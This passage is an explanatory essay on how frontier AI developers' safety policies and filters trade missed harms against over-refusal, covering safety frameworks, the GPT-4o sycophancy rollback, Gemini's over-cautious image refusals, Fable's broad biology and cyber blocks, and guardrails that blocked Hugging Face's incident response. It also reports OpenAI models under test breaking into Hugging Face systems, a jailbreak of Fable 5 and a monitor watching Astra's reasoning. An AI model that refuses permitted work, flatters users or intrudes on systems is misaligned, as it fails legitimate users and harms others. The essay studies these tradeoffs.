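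The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on safety cases. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, a corporate governance body must judge the safety case adequate before the model's general release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 because it reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

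### What the thresholds leave out

These rules are about rare and very large harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers risks that California law defines as "catastrophic", meaning that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists nine elements they share. These elements include conditions for halting development, the timing of tests, and outside oversight, but not a limit on over-refusal.

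The always-refuse policy would therefore pass most of these checks. OpenAI's check that a model behaves as intended might stop it, if the check includes harmless requests. Otherwise, the decision falls to whoever judges whether the product is good enough to sell.

Over-refusal can also make it harder to tell whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. A model that refuses to answer test questions about viruses looks as if it knows little about them. One of METR's nine elements is therefore to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which laboratories often do with a version trained not to refuse.

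### Two releases that went wrong

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained its decision to release the new version in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The usual offline tests looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Several expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions.

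The A/B tests were also a weak check on this update, because OpenAI took users' approval as a reason to release a model it had partly trained to win that approval. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. These grounds are broader than those in the Preparedness Framework. They don't explicitly include over-refusal, although a model that refuses ordinary requests is arguably unreliable.

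In February 2024, three weeks after adding image generation to its Gemini app, Google stopped the app from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as some historical scenes. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

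Only the second cause is over-refusal. Raghavan did not say which metrics Google had consulted before the launch or whether anyone had raised a warning, so outsiders can't tell whether Google was measuring over-refusal. If the model grew more cautious from one version to the next, running the same few hundred harmless prompts on every version would probably have revealed it.

Google immediately responded by refusing every request for a picture of a person. It promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on. About six months later, it restored the feature with a newer image model, at first only for paying users.

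### Filters outside the model

A laboratory can also release a less cautious checkpoint and put a filter around it, usually a classifier like the guard added to the Arabic models. If a filter's errors are independent of the model's, then

B with filter = 1 − (1 − B)(1 − f)

H with filter = 1 − (1 − H)(1 − s)

where f is the share of harmless requests that the filter stops and s is the share of harmful ones. Suppose a checkpoint has a B of 1% and an H of 95%, and the filter stops 0.5% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones. Together they have a B of 1.5% and an H of 99.5%. Reaching the same H by moving the model's own threshold, with d′ unchanged, would raise B to about 8%.

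The filter does better because it adds a second check, but the two checks are seldom independent. A disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter. If the filter caught only half of the harmful requests that got past the model, H would be 97.5%. Moving the threshold instead would reach the same H with a B of about 2.2%, so the filter's advantage would be small.

Even a good filter produces many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. The model alone would fail to refuse five of them, and the filter in the first example would stop four or five of those. The filter would also stop about 4,950 harmless requests that the model would have answered, or roughly 1,100 for each failure it prevents.

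Anthropic uses this approach for Claude Fable, whose filters usually pass a blocked request to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block until better controls on access exist |
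| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Analysing logs after an attack | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it would prefer to allow. It calls these the "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin serves the same purpose as the threshold c, except that Anthropic can change it without retraining the model.

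Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In August, the retrained filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

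If the new filter lets through nothing it should stop, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false alarms. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally stops harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so readers can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from better separation of harmful and harmless requests and how much from a smaller safety margin. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, so Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research, according to Anthropic.

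### How often filters get in the way

Companies rarely publish the share of harmless requests that their filters block. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, but that figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms. The figure also depends on session length. If 4% of 20-request sessions trigger a filter, and each request has the same independent chance of triggering it, about a third of 200-request sessions will trigger it. A rate that seems low for conversations could therefore be a serious nuisance for an agent working through a long task.

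Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, points to another measure, the safeguards' effect on ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards. Mythos 5.1, the same model with the safeguards used for approved users, scored 60.9%. If the filters account for the whole gap, they prevent the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do. Kelly also objects that a company can loosen or tighten a filter at any time, and that businesses relying on the filter have no control over this.

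OpenAI's Astra itself refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk, so the same checkpoint is stricter for some users than for others. A separate system monitors the model's reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warned before the launch that these safeguards would create "more friction than we ultimately intend". They might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's API stop. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

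Fable 5 originally had safeguards against some work on developing language models, which Anthropic made invisible to reduce false alarms. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Willison, the company said that people can probe a visible filter for weak spots, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible filter can have a narrower target and so produces few false alarms. But users couldn't tell when it had affected their results. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallbacks visible.

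Whether a model stays on the market can also depend on a filter. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls after someone found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure is equivalent to H for a single kind of attack.

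### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to make sure safety and security measures keep up with development.

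Anthropic had made the opposite choice with Fable 5 in June, using a very broad filter instead of delaying the model. The pause is also in some tension with the February change to Anthropic's scaling policy, because the company is holding back its own models without waiting for competitors to do the same. The company no longer has a general commitment to pause, but it can still decide to.

Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as willing to extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

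"Until the filters improve" could mean until they miss fewer attacks, raise fewer false alarms, or both. If Anthropic looked only at missed attacks, it could end the pause immediately by widening the safety margin. The pause makes most sense if the company also counts the false alarms that a wider margin would cause for users.

### How much over-refusal to accept

Anthropic argues for wide margins because wrongly helping someone can do far more harm than wrongly refusing them. A biologist who gets an answer from a weaker model loses some time, or perhaps a good idea, while someone who gets help with a biological weapon could kill a great many people. The company also argues that the content of a request doesn't always show whether the person means harm. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to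 grow the pathogen they want to protect against. People with bad intentions can present their work as research of this kind.

False alarms are also easier to fix than harmful answers. Anthropic could correct its biology filter two months after launch, but it could not have recalled weapon instructions that a model had already given out.

The best-known argument on the other side comes from an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security staff tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' guardrails blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on its own computers.

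Hugging Face did not name the provider, but *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's. If so, the refusal was a mistake under Anthropic's own standard for Fable 5, which classes log analysis and incident response as benign. The logs contained large amounts of real attack code, which makes the mistake understandable.

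David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, drew the broader conclusion from the case that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also cited one developer's claim, not based on a controlled comparison, that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after American models refused to.

A refusal prevents harm only if the person can't get equally good help elsewhere. In the filter example, the model refused about 1,100 harmless requests for each failure it prevented. If half of the people behind those failures would have used another model instead, that number doubles to about 2,200 for each refusal that made a difference. Legitimate users can switch too, so refusing them does less harm. Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours, and its data never left its own systems. A hospital without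 the staff or hardware to run a large model would have been worse off.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It tries to block Fable from finding security flaws that other widely available models would miss, while letting it find those they can already detect. Its disagreement with Sacks is therefore partly about which tasks belong in each group and how wide the margin around the dangerous ones should be. The case for a wide margin is stronger in biology, where Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable could give a malicious user abilities unavailable anywhere else, than in routine security work that models with public weights already do well.

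Checking who is asking would help more than moving the threshold, because an attacker and a defender can submit the same logs. Anthropic and OpenAI offer looser safeguards to approved users, through a verification programme for life scientists and a security programme called Daybreak Blue. But approval takes time, which a company under attack may not have. SANS, which trains security specialists, advises defenders to test a capable open-weight model before they need one.
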